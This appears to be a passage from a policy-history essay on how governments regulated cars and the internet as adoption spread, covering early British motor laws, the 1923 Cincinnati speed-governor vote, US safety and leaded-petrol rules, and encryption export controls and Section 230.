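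Parliament freed light vehicles from these rules in 1896 but held them to a speed limit of 12 miles per hour. The Motor Car Act of 1903 raised the limit to 20. It also required owners to register each car and display its number, and drivers to hold a licence. In the United States, Connecticut set speed limits for cars in 1901, and New York began registering them the same year. The Australian state of Victoria introduced registration and licensing in 1909 but left out speed limits, even though Nic Raghnaill notes that many Australians were afraid of the car.

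All of this happened in what Moor would have called the introduction stage. According to *Putting the Car Before the Horse* (2024), the United States had about 8,000 motor vehicles in 1900 and almost 500,000 in 1910. The country had about 92 million people in 1910.

### The royal commission and the dust

Records from the time are more complicated than a story about cars that is often used to illustrate Collingridge's dilemma. In the story, a British royal commission (a formal public inquiry) examined motor cars in their first years and decided that their worst fault was dust, because officials did not yet see the more serious harms.

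The Gazette (1905), the British state's official journal, printed the commission's instructions that September. The seven commissioners were to examine how the motor laws were working, what other countries did, whether cars damaged the roads and whether motorists should pay more. The instructions don't mention dust, but a minister confirmed that the commission could consider it, according to Hansard (1905), the record of parliamentary debates. Many people wanted it to, because few roads were tarred and a fast car in dry weather covered crops, houses and walkers in dust. By May 1906, the minister John Burns was forwarding complaints from Cheshire and elsewhere to the commissioners (Hansard, 1906).

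People already knew that cars killed. *The Automobile* (1901), an article from Buffalo, New York, said the city had had enough accidents to justify some supervision of drivers. *Annotations* (1904), a medical journal's comment on dust, mentions "the risk of a sudden and violent death" in passing, along with the smell of petrol and the dirt. The commission reported in July 1906. Its recommendations, as listed by The Spectator (1906), included a 12 mph limit in towns and at dangerous corners, a wider duty to stop after an accident and a special penalty for being drunk in charge of a car.

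The commissioners had seen the danger, but they could not have known how many people cars would kill once there were millions of them, or how cars would rearrange cities. In the notation used earlier for Collingridge's dilemma, *p* was already close to 1 for fatal accidents, but *H* was unknown. People understood the scale only much later. Braun and Randell (2025) found that early road deaths in the United States caused outrage, but that people came to treat road deaths as a public health issue only in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

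To reduce dust, the commission recommended harder, better-built roads, paid for partly by taxes on motorists. The government did nothing at first. Cunnane's *Royal conclusions* recounts that the 1909 budget then introduced a licence duty that rose with engine power from two to forty guineas, and a petrol tax of threepence a gallon. Better roads also made driving faster and more pleasant, so the remedy for dust, the harm everyone had noticed, probably put more cars on the road.

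### Speed limits and speed caps in Britain

The commission also wanted to abolish the general 20 mph limit. *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars*, a 1906 press report, says that chief constables wished to keep it, even though the police in 46 of 88 counties didn't use it and relied on the offence of reckless driving. Parliament kept the limit for another quarter of a century, and drivers increasingly ignored it. *Road Law* (Evening Post, 1929) called it "disregarded". In 1929 a second royal commission again recommended having no general limit for cars (*Drastic Motor Law Changes*, Daily Press, 1929), and Parliament dropped the limit in 1930.

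In 1934, a year of record road casualties, Parliament passed a 30 mph limit for built-up areas, which took effect in March 1935 and is still the default in England. Britain had far more cars by then than in 1906, when the first commission wanted to abolish the general limit. Some people disliked the new limit. ETA's *The 100 years' war for safer roads* (2024) reproduces a newspaper cutting from March 1935 about a boy who found eight of the new signs while fishing in a Hampshire pond.

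In 1908, one MP had proposed a much stronger control, asking Burns to refuse registration to any car capable of more than 20 mph. Another suggested a limit of 15 mph. According to Hansard (1908), Burns replied that the royal commission had considered compulsory mechanical limits in detail and decided against them. When a third MP pointed out that an automatic governor already existed, Burns, who was an engineer, said he knew how governors could be tampered with.

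Britain had 88,600 cars in May 1906, about two for every thousand people. Judged by the number of users, this was the right time for a design rule, and the minister had national authority, which a city lacks. He refused to make the rule because he thought the device wouldn't work. Nobody had built enough of the devices to show that they would, and without a rule nobody had much reason to build more.

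### Cincinnati votes on a speed governor

American city law at first favored pedestrians. Historian Peter Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* gives many examples. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down Joliet's rule that pedestrians cross at right angles or on crosswalks. A New York traffic judge said in 1923 that "Nobody has any inherent right to run an automobile at all." Juries tended to make the driver pay, regardless of who was at fault. When police in Kansas City tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with parasols.

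Cincinnati Magazine describes a bargain that Cincinnati, a city of about 400,000 people, tried in 1917. Cars were to go no faster than 8 mph in the business district and 15 mph in residential areas, and in return pedestrians had to keep to sidewalks and crosswalks. The police arrested pedestrians, including a schoolteacher who had just stepped off a streetcar, but motorists generally ignored the speed limits. Cars soon killed more than 100 people a year.

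In June 1922 a small committee began collecting signatures to put an ordinance on the ballot. The ordinance would require every car driven within the city limits to have a governor, a device that stopped it from going faster than 25 mph. A lawyer chaired the committee, and its members included two railroad men, a letter carrier and the president of a rubber company. All of its money, $1,392.66, came from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer of barrel stoppers who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The campaign told voters that their children's lives were at stake.

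The opponents raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, some of them large corporations. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council joined car sellers in the coalition. Realtors predicted that property values would fall. Full-page advertisements warned that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city", and a congressman said the courts would find the ordinance unreasonable and refuse to enforce it.

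Voters rejected the measure in 1923 by 92,427 to 14,012. Cars killed 103 people in Cincinnati that year, 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934. Cincinnati Magazine reports 64 deaths for a recent year, after decades of changes to roads, medicine and vehicles, including the federal safety standards that began in the 1960s.

Some of the opponents' points were sound. Cincinnati is hilly, and a driver could coast downhill in neutral as fast as the car would roll. The rule also covered visitors, so a farmer driving in from Kentucky, just across the river, would have needed a governor too. Most of these difficulties came from how the committee designed the rule. Cincinnati had no authority over car factories, so it had to make owners fit a device to cars already on the road. A national rule for new cars could have used a small number of factories, above all Ford's, as the control point.

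### How pedestrians lost the street

*Fighting Traffic* (Norton, 2008) argues that the Cincinnati vote and others like it frightened car clubs, dealers and manufacturers into organising. By the mid-1920s they were calling themselves "motordom". Until then they had often worked with safety reformers and traffic engineers, but this worked against their interests. The reformers usually blamed the driver when a car hit a child, and the engineers wanted to move as many people as possible through crowded streets, where private cars took up a lot of space per person.

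Motordom therefore began to argue in terms of freedom. It claimed that driving was a free choice and that low speed limits were oppressive. An Ohio car club complained of people "hog-tying the automobile". Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned colleagues that publicity about deaths could bring almost unbearable restrictions. He wanted to persuade city people that "the streets are made for vehicles to run upon."

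The campaign covered laws, manners and engineering. "Jaywalker" was in use as an insult before jaywalking became an offence, since a "jay" was a country bumpkin who didn't know how to behave in a city. The American Automobile Association, the motorists' own organisation, took over from local safety councils as the leader in school safety, teaching children how to behave near traffic. Norton's measure of success is that in 1920 most people who crossed in mid-block would have objected to being called jaywalkers, while after 1930 most would have agreed that they were jaywalking.

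The most influential law was the Los Angeles traffic ordinance of 1925, which required pedestrians downtown to cross at crosswalks and obey signals. A business-backed traffic commission had promoted it. Earlier rules had failed partly because people ignored them. Los Angeles had learned from Chicago that pedestrians would ignore signals timed only for cars, so the ordinance gave them a turn to cross. A national conference on street safety, convened by the US Commerce Department, drew on the ordinance for a model published in 1928, and cities across the country adopted versions of the model.

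Motordom didn't invent the rule confining pedestrians to crosswalks. Cincinnati had adopted it in 1917 as part of a deal that also slowed cars down, and Norton mentions that streetcar companies sometimes wanted stricter control of pedestrians too. In the 1920s, drivers were gradually released from their part of the Cincinnati deal, but pedestrians still had to use crosswalks. *Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law* (2021) describes the outcome as non-drivers giving up historical rights so that a dangerous technology could operate safely.

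### Roads, suburbs and streetcars

In 1930 a city council could still have reversed a traffic ordinance in an afternoon, but construction over the next forty years made such a reversal much less useful. Norton describes how engineers came to treat urban roads as a product that motorists bought through their taxes and that cities should supply on demand. More driving brought in more money to build roads, and the new roads encouraged more driving. This resembles the hedging circle that Collingridge found in electricity planning, where building for a forecast made the forecast come true.

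Streetcars declined for several reasons. They ran on fixed tracks in streets that were filling with cars, and people who had once seen cars as the obstruction began to see streetcars that way. Their passengers moved to suburbs too thinly settled to support a streetcar line under any owner. General Motors and other firms faced criminal charges connected with buying up and dismantling streetcar systems. Nic Raghnaill calls the popular account that blames them for the whole decline highly controversial, since urban policy, road funding and people's choice of where to live also mattered.

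By the middle of the century, most American households could no longer easily go back to the streetcar. But this dependence on cars developed after the political defeat, so it can't explain why Cincinnati voted as it did in 1923, when the streetcars were still running and most of the suburban highways had not been built.

Some cities have since restricted cars' access to their streets. Copenhagen closed its main shopping street, Strøget, to cars in 1962, and many European cities followed with pedestrian zones. Singapore began charging drivers to enter its centre in 1975, and London did in 2003. Stockholm tried a charge for seven months in 2006, and traffic into the centre fell by about a fifth. Polls before the trial had shown most residents opposed, but in a referendum afterwards a narrow majority voted to keep the charge. Unlike Stockholm's voters, almost none of the voters in Cincinnati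 had seen the device they were voting on in use.

California and New York City have relaxed even their rules against jaywalking, which had stood for about a century, at very little cost. Since 2023, police in California have been able to stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only when there is an immediate danger of a collision, and New York City legalised it in 2024.

The speed governor has also returned in a weaker form. Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras or maps to identify the local limit and warns the driver or eases off the power. Drivers can override it or switch it off for the journey. Heavy lorries, however, have been required by European rules since the 1990s to have limiters that cap their speed at 90 kilometres per hour. Most lorries belong to haulage firms, which can pass on the cost and gain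 something if their competitors have to slow down too, whereas private motorists get no such compensation.

### Ownership or organisation?

The table applies the four questions set out at the start to the main measures. For proposals that failed, the cost column lists the people they would have burdened.

| Measure | Car use at the time | Result | Who paid | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British registration and licensing, 1904 | 51,000 cars a year later | Became routine | Owners and drivers | Still in force |
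| British 20 mph limit, 1904 | The same | Many drivers ignored it | Drivers who were caught | Dropped in 1930; 30 mph in towns from 1935 |
| British mechanical speed cap, 1908 | About 2 cars per 1,000 people | Minister refused | Makers and buyers | Optional speed assistance a century later |
| Cincinnati speed governor, 1923 | Roughly a third of US households | Voters refused | Every driver in the city | None in Cincinnati |
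| American crosswalk rules, 1910s and 1920s | Rising to half of US households | Ignored, then accepted | People on foot | Some places have relaxed them |
| EU speed assistance, 2024 | Most households | In all new cars; drivers can override it | Buyers of new cars | In force |

The 1923 figure is a straight-line estimate between 25% of households in 1920 and a little over 50% in 1930, so it could easily be several percentage points off. Cincinnati's share was probably lower than the national one, because cars had spread fastest in the countryside and Norton notes that most city families still did not own one early in the motor age.

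That makes it hard to blame the defeat on the number of car owners. Even if every voter with a car at home voted against the governor, those voters would have had to make up about 74% of the electorate for voters without cars to have split evenly. If they made up a third, about 80% of voters without cars also voted no. Cars were well into their permeation stage by then, but the measure failed mainly because people without cars voted against it.

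Norton attributes the outcome to organisation. The car business had money, national associations and a direct interest in the result, while pedestrians included nearly everyone and so had no association. Readers of the *St. Louis Star* wrote in to suggest forming an anti-automobile league. In Cincinnati, the car side had 2,200 donors and its opponents had one. Organisation fits the evidence better than car ownership does, but it depended partly on adoption. Dealers and motor clubs could afford to campaign because the dealers had already sold millions of cars and the clubs had signed up the buyers.

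Other historians give more weight to the public's wish for cars. Flink's *Car Culture* rejects the industry's flattering story that it created car culture despite public apathy or hostility. By 1903, when Henry Ford founded his company, newspapers and magazines were full of predictions that the car would soon replace the horse. Clay McShane's *Down the Asphalt Path* (1994) covers the early traffic deaths in American streets but, as Norton acknowledges, gives them much less weight than Norton does. If Flink is right, many people without a car in 1923 hoped to buy one and voted with that in mind.

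Norton's evidence of resistance comes largely from judges, editors and people who wrote letters to newspapers. It shows that the anger was real and that officials shared it, but is weaker evidence of how common it was. The Cincinnati vote provides a count, with 13% supporting the speed governor. Many of the other 87% may still have wanted slower cars but disliked this way of getting them, since opponents had argued about lost business and coasting downhill, not drivers' freedom to speed. Voters might have responded differently to a national rule for new cars, but no referendum was held on one.

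Perez would expect a failure here, in the middle of a long boom. Britain's return to a speed limit in 1935, during the slump, also fits her timing, but the record casualties of 1934, when Parliament passed it, explain it more simply than the financial crash does. The inference from Moor's stages fits less well, because it implies that a mechanical cap should have been easiest to impose in 1908, when a minister with national powers rejected it. By then many people already thought of the car as permanent. In 1904, when Britain had perhaps one car for every thousand people, *Annotations* told its readers to take it for granted that "the motor-car has come to stay" and that denouncing it was "a vain hope".

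## Car safety and exhaust rules, 1965 to 1996

By the 1960s, most American households depended on a car. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Figure 2-8 Household Vehicle Ownership* (2015) shows that 78.5% had at least one vehicle in 1960 and 82.5% in 1970, and interpolating between them gives about 81% for 1966. The Federal Highway Administration counted 78.1 million cars that year. The federal government started regulating how companies built cars then, which was a bad time to start if governments lose control of a technology as ownership spreads. Over the next thirty years, it still changed the design of every new car and took the lead out of petrol. It also tried to make drivers fasten their seat belts, but Congress cancelled that rule after fourteen months.

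### The safety act of 1966

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), an evaluation for the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that annual deaths among people riding in American cars and light trucks rose from 28,183 in 1960 to 39,130 in 1966. In November 1965 a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety in their designs. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and in March 1966 its president had to apologise to a Senate subcommittee. Congress then passed a car safety law with no votes against it in either house, and President Johnson signed it that September. *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001), a lecture outline from the Center for Public Health Law, also lists the insurance industry among the groups behind the law. The law followed a corporate scandal rather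 than a financial crash, and it came long after Perez's turning point.

The act let the federal government set mandatory standards for every new car sold in the country. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists the main requirements of the 1960s: seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, a windscreen that is hard to penetrate, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel.

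Manufacturers adopted the energy-absorbing column quickly. Kahane's figures show it in none of the 1966 models, 63% of the 1967 models and all of the 1968 models. But the 1967 cars went on sale at about the time Johnson signed the act, so manufacturers must have been working on the column already, and the act can't have caused all of the change.

In 1960, 4.26 vehicle occupants died for every 100 million miles of travel. By 2012 the rate had fallen 81%, to 0.82. Kahane attributes the fall about equally to two groups of changes. Alone, better-equipped vehicles and greater use of seat belts would have cut the risk to 44% of its 1960 level. Safer roads, less drunk driving, better medical care, a smaller share of young drivers and other changes would have cut it to 43%. Together they cut it to 19% (0.44 × 0.43).

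Kahane estimates that vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012. Kahane starts with the people who died in modern cars and calculates how many more would have died without each device. In one example, 1,000 drivers die in frontal crashes in cars with 1960 equipment. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121 of them, three-point belts another 369 and airbags another 129, leaving 381 dead. The total includes lives saved by devices that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, or before a standard required them, so it overstates what regulation achieved.

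Car buyers paid for the equipment. NHTSA studies that Kahane summarises put the cost at $839 for an average 2001 car, about 4% of its price, and at roughly $544,000 for each life saved in 2002.

### Did drivers cancel out the gains?

Kahane's method assumes that each crash would have happened even without the safety features. If safer cars led people to drive faster and crash more, the estimate would miss those extra crashes. The economist Sam Peltzman had raised this problem decades earlier in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), where he argued that the standards made an accident less harmful to the driver and so encouraged more risk-taking. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalled asking a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without seat belts. When they compared the estimate with the actual rate, they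 could find no benefit. Peltzman concluded that more deaths among people outside cars had offset the lives saved inside them.

Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that Peltzman had relied on trends in published death totals, while other researchers had found that seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced occupant deaths in crashes. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger.

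Other studies are kinder to Peltzman. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most earlier tests had found some offsetting, though with aggregate data. Their own study of individual drivers found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, which suggested that drivers were trading the extra safety for quicker trips. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, found that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left driver casualties about the same.<br>

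*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* is weak evidence about commuters, though, because it studies racing drivers, who are paid to use added safety to go faster.

Peltzman's study also came very early. By Kahane's estimate, safety equipment prevented only 5% of potential occupant deaths in 1972 and 7% in 1974, because many older cars were still on the road and few people wore belts. Actual deaths fell by 20% between 1973 and 1974, during an energy crisis that also brought in a national 55 mph speed limit. A 5% reduction could easily go unnoticed in annual totals that varied this much.

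Later figures make it unlikely that riskier driving cancelled out all of the safety gains, at least for people inside cars. Any extra risk-taking would appear in Kahane's "everything else". Between 1983 and 2012, vehicle improvements and belt use halved the risk. If drivers had offset that whole gain, "everything else" would have doubled, unless better roads and medicine had halved it. Instead, it fell from 51% of its 1960 level to 43%.

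### Taking the lead out of petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the early 1920s to raise its octane rating, which helps prevent engine knock. Officials soon had a chance to stop them. In October 1924, five workers died of poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive. New York City banned leaded petrol, and the company selling the additive suspended sales in 1925. But in 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and asked for more research, and sales resumed. By 1973, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, petrol contained 2 to 3 grams of lead per gallon, which added up to about 200,000 tons of lead a year.

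Efforts to reduce smog gave regulators a second chance to restrict leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required such deep cuts in exhaust fumes that most manufacturers fitted catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to their 1975 models. The Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline* recounts that the EPA ordered the production of unleaded petrol in 1973 to protect the converters. Demand then shifted from leaded to unleaded petrol as new cars replaced old ones.

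The EPA also limited lead in petrol directly, on health grounds. It issued its first reduction standards in 1973, but the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, challenged them in court and did not lose until 1976. The agency tightened the limit in 1982 and let refiners trade lead allowances, so refiners that could cut lead at lower cost made more of the cuts. In 1985 the EPA ordered a further 90% reduction, to 0.10 grams per gallon, starting in January 1986. Leaded petrol made up only 0.6% of sales by 1995, and a ban on selling it for road vehicles took effect in January 1996.

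The Cry Wolf Project quotes one opponent, George Rausch, telling an audience that they had no more lead in their blood than people in New Guinea, and that taking lead out of the air wouldn't take it out of their bodies. Blood tests in national health surveys proved him wrong. The average level fell from 12.8 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to 2.8 around 1990, and EBSCO's *Leaded gasoline ban* puts the eventual fall at more than 90%. Petrol was not the only source of lead, and manufacturers also stopped using it in house paint and in the solder on food cans.

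### The car that would not start

Most Americans didn't wear seat belts in the early 1970s, so NHTSA wanted cars to protect people automatically, mainly with airbags. When it became clear that airbags would be late, the agency required an ignition interlock on 1974 models as a stopgap. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the engine would start only if someone was in the driver's seat and the belts were latched or pulled out more than four inches. The driver also had to sit down before fastening the belt, because owners had defeated an earlier warning buzzer by leaving the belt buckled behind them.

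The interlock made more people buckle up. Observers at 138 sites found 59% of drivers belted in 1974 models, compared with 28% in 1973 models, which had only a buzzer and a light. A study in 19 cities found 67% and 28% for the same model years. The effect then faded as drivers disconnected the device. NHTSA could have predicted this from its one earlier trial, in which a third of rental-car drivers said they would disconnect such a system in their own cars.

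In October 1974, when about 84% of households had a vehicle, the U.S. Congress passed the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which barred NHTSA from requiring seat belt interlocks. Gerald Ford's *Statement by the President* (1974) urged Americans to wear their belts but called the interlock "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and a chime lasting four to eight seconds. In a test at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder.

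The ban has lasted in some form for half a century. The U.S. Code (2009) did not even let manufacturers meet a safety standard by choosing an interlock. The current U.S. Code does, but it still forbids the government from requiring one.

### What drivers noticed

Four American companies and a few importers sold nearly all the new cars, so NHTSA could reach nearly every buyer by regulating a small number of firms. The EPA had to regulate refineries, which outnumbered the car firms but were still far fewer than the drivers. Cincinnati's proposed speed cap of 1923 would have applied to car owners instead.

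The interlock, however, also applied only to new cars and came from the same few factories. The difference was that drivers had to deal with it on every trip. A collapsible steering column requires no action from drivers, and most never learn that they have one. Unleaded petrol was slightly more noticeable because it usually cost more, and some drivers ruined their converters by filling up with leaded. But it went into the tank in the same way and the car ran normally. When Congress ended the interlock, it was still willing to impose more on carmakers, and the same act made them repair certain safety defects free of charge.

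A national survey in 1978 found that the public preferred, by two to one, automatic crash protection to measures that "force" people to wear belts. The next federal rule allows a rough comparison, because manufacturers could comply with either airbags or belts that moved into place by themselves. The Department of Transportation issued the rule in 1984, requiring automatic protection in new cars, phased in from the 1987 models. In 1990, 40% of new cars had automatic two-point belts and 26% had airbags. By 1997 all had airbags and none had those belts. Annoyance was not the only reason for the change, since the belts were also cumbersome and unreliable, and a 1991 law had made airbags compulsory by then.

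State seat belt laws complicate this explanation. They also forced drivers to buckle up, under threat of fines, yet by 1992 they covered 93% of the population. Carmakers helped to pass them by setting up a lobbying organisation called Traffic Safety Now, because under the 1984 order the government might drop the requirement for automatic protection if states covering two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. Not enough states met the deadline, but most of the laws stayed. A rule that drivers noticed could survive when a well-funded industry wanted it. The interlock had no such support, and NHTSA had introduced it with very little testing.

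### How long a new-car rule takes

A standard for new cars leaves the existing ones alone, which makes it easier to pass but slow to work. Suppose owners replace 7% of the cars on the road each year, and every car is equally likely to go. After *n* years, the share built to the new standard is

1 − 0.93^*n*

This comes to 52% after ten years and 77% after twenty. We can check this against three real improvements in Kahane's tables. Some cars already had each improvement before it reached every new model, so the formula in the table starts from 15% instead of zero.

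| Years since all new cars had it | Formula, 7% a year | Rear shoulder belts (1990) | Side-impact protection (1997) | Head-impact protection (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 17% | 13% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 50% | 45% | 48% |
| 9 | 56% | 73% | 68% | 64% |

The real fleet changed faster than the formula predicts, partly because owners tend to scrap the oldest cars first. But the share after nine years fell from 73% to 64% between the first improvement and the last, probably because cars now last longer. Older cars that stayed on the road also prolonged the phase-out of leaded petrol, according to Green Car Reports' *Leaded gasoline taken off sale 20 years ago this month*.

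Kahane's figures also allow a rough estimate of how many lives earlier action would have saved. If the safety improvements had all come ten years earlier, equipment would have prevented 9% of potential occupant deaths in 1966, as it did in 1976, instead of less than 1%. By this estimate, about 27,000 more people would have survived from 1966 to 1974. This assumes that manufacturers could have built the equipment in the late 1950s. They had offered factory-fitted lap belts since 1956, but some of the other devices might have taken longer.

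The ten-year gap between the interlock and the first state belt laws also led to deaths. Kahane estimates that safety technology saved 4,835 lives in 1984 and 11,292 in 1988, mostly because of the new laws. Millions of the belts that people began to wear had been in their cars for years. Many drivers were disconnecting the interlock, so it would not have saved all of those lives, but lasting pressure to buckle up from 1974 on could have saved thousands of people a year by the early 1980s.

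The delay was longer for lead, with almost half a century between the Surgeon General's committee and the first federal limits. If lead use then fell in a straight line from 200,000 tons in 1973 to almost nothing in 1986, Americans burned another 1.3 million tons during the phase-out.

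## The internet: encryption, liability, sales tax and privacy

A standard for new cars took decades to reach every car on the road. Online services can change much faster, because a company can alter its website for every user overnight. But software is easy to copy, and nobody can recall a program once copies are in circulation. Governments' leverage over the internet therefore depended heavily on what they were trying to control.

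The table shows the share of people online when governments first settled each question and when they returned to it. The surveys used define being online differently, so only large differences between the shares mean much.

| Lever | First decision | Share online | Revisited | Share online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (US) | Key-escrow proposal, 1993 | About 2% | Export controls loosened, 2000 | 52% of adults |
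| Liability for users' posts (US) | Section 230, 1996 | About 20% of adults | New exception, 2018; appeals court ruling, 2026 | 89%, then about 95% |
| Sales tax (US) | *Quill* ruling, 1992 | Under 2% | *Wayfair* ruling, 2018 | 89% |
| Privacy (EU) | Data protection directive, 1995 | A few per cent | General Data Protection Regulation, 2018 | About 85% |
| Filtering and licensing (China) | Gateway rule, 1996 | Under 0.1% | Cybersecurity Law, 2017 | 54% |

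### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption as a munition, and a company needed a licence to export it. For ordinary commercial software, the government usually granted a licence only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits.

A 40-bit key is a string of 40 zeros and ones, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. Each further bit doubles the number. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. At the same rate, searching the same share of 56-bit keys would have taken 2^16 times as long, or about 26 years. No computer on Earth could have found a 128-bit key this way.

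The export rules didn't stop Americans from using strong encryption at home, and the police feared that it would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called key escrow. Manufacturers would put a government-designed chip, the Clipper chip, into telephones. The government would split each chip's unique key in two and deposit the halves with separate agencies. During a call, the chip would send data identifying itself, so that police with legal authority could get both halves of the key and listen.

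The scheme was voluntary, and hardly anyone outside government wanted a phone if the government held a copy of its encryption key. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could get around the government's access. The receiving chip verified the identifying block with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a caller could try random blocks until one passed, after about 65,000 attempts on average. The administration had given up on the chip by 1996.

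By then, people who wanted strong encryption could already get it free. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case without charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed edition of a newer version and legally rebuilt the working program from it.

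In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals court agreed in 1999. The appeals court was preparing to rehear the case when the government loosened its export rules in January 2000. The new rules let companies export retail encryption of any strength to most countries after a one-time review, and let programmers publish free source code if they notified the government.

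A simple calculation shows why copying made the old rule so hard to enforce. Suppose 1,000 people have a program and each has only a 1% chance of ever sending it abroad. The chance that none of them does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Once a single copy gets out, people abroad can make as many more as they like for nothing. If 1% of new cars break a safety standard, the other 99% still comply, but one illegal export of a program can defeat the whole rule. (Open-weight AI models are copyable in the same way.)

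The controls did affect people who weren't trying to evade them. Netscape and Microsoft made most web browsers, and both shipped versions with weakened encryption abroad for years. The two companies were control points for ordinary users, but a spy or a criminal could download PGP. The weak encryption outlasted the rule. In 2015, researchers found that millions of websites still accepted the old export-grade keys and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

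Adoption explains little of this failure. PGP spread beyond government control when no more than 2% of Americans were online, well before what Moor would have called permeation. Growing use contributed more to the government's retreat in 2000, because online shopping needed strong encryption and American firms were losing sales to foreign competitors. Governments have since regained some leverage through large companies. In early 2025, after Britain reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. They could still encrypt files themselves with free software, though most people never do.

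### Section 230

In the early 1990s, a federal court held that CompuServe, an online service that did not review its users' posts, was not liable for defamatory ones. In 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable because it moderated its message boards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, Representative Chris Cox called the Prodigy ruling "backward". Cox and fellow Representative Ron Wyden wanted services to be able to remove offensive material without becoming responsible for everything they left up.

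Their answer became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) describes its two main protections. Courts may not treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided, and a service is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. Services remain responsible for content they develop themselves. The immunity does not cover federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and states may enforce laws consistent with it.

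In 1997 a federal appeals court read the law broadly, as barring suits over a publisher's traditional choices, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter content. Other courts followed, dismissing claims of defamation, negligence, housing discrimination and cyberstalking. A service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal, but most courts have held that merely sorting or recommending posts with a neutral algorithm isn't a material contribution.

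Congress has narrowed the law only slightly. In 2018 it removed the immunity for certain sex-trafficking claims. Members introduced dozens of other proposals over the following years, but none had passed by February 2024. One reason is that the parties disagree about what to change. According to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, Democrats have mostly wanted services to remove more harmful content, while Republicans have wanted them to remove conservative speech less often.

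The two sides have found it easier to agree on repeal. In December 2025 five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dick Durbin. A House bill, the *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), would make the law expire on 31 December 2026. Three months later the Senate Commerce Committee was still hearing testimony on whether and how to change the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026).

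Courts have gone further than Congress by distinguishing between what users post and how companies design their products. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Meta faced thousands of suits over features of Facebook and Instagram. The trial judge found that Section 230 barred some of the claims but let others proceed. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to hear Meta's immediate appeal. It held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued, so a company that loses an early motion normally has to wait until the end of the case to appeal.

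That can matter a lot even if the defendant eventually wins. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected that services without Meta's money would have to pay to fight suits that the law forbids, and would take down users' speech to avoid them. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) blamed the courts, rather than Congress, for several years of steady erosion of Section 230.

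Section 230 still has considerable force. In March 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit over fraudulent investment adverts on Meta's services because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the adverts (Eslinger, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, 2026). But Massachusetts's highest court held that the law did not stop the state from suing over Meta's design choices. Meta asked the Supreme Court in August to review that decision (MLex, *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms*, 2026), and also filed a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) in a similar case from Nevada. Nearly all adults are now online, up from a fifth when Congress passed the law, and its limits are still unsettled.

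### Sales tax

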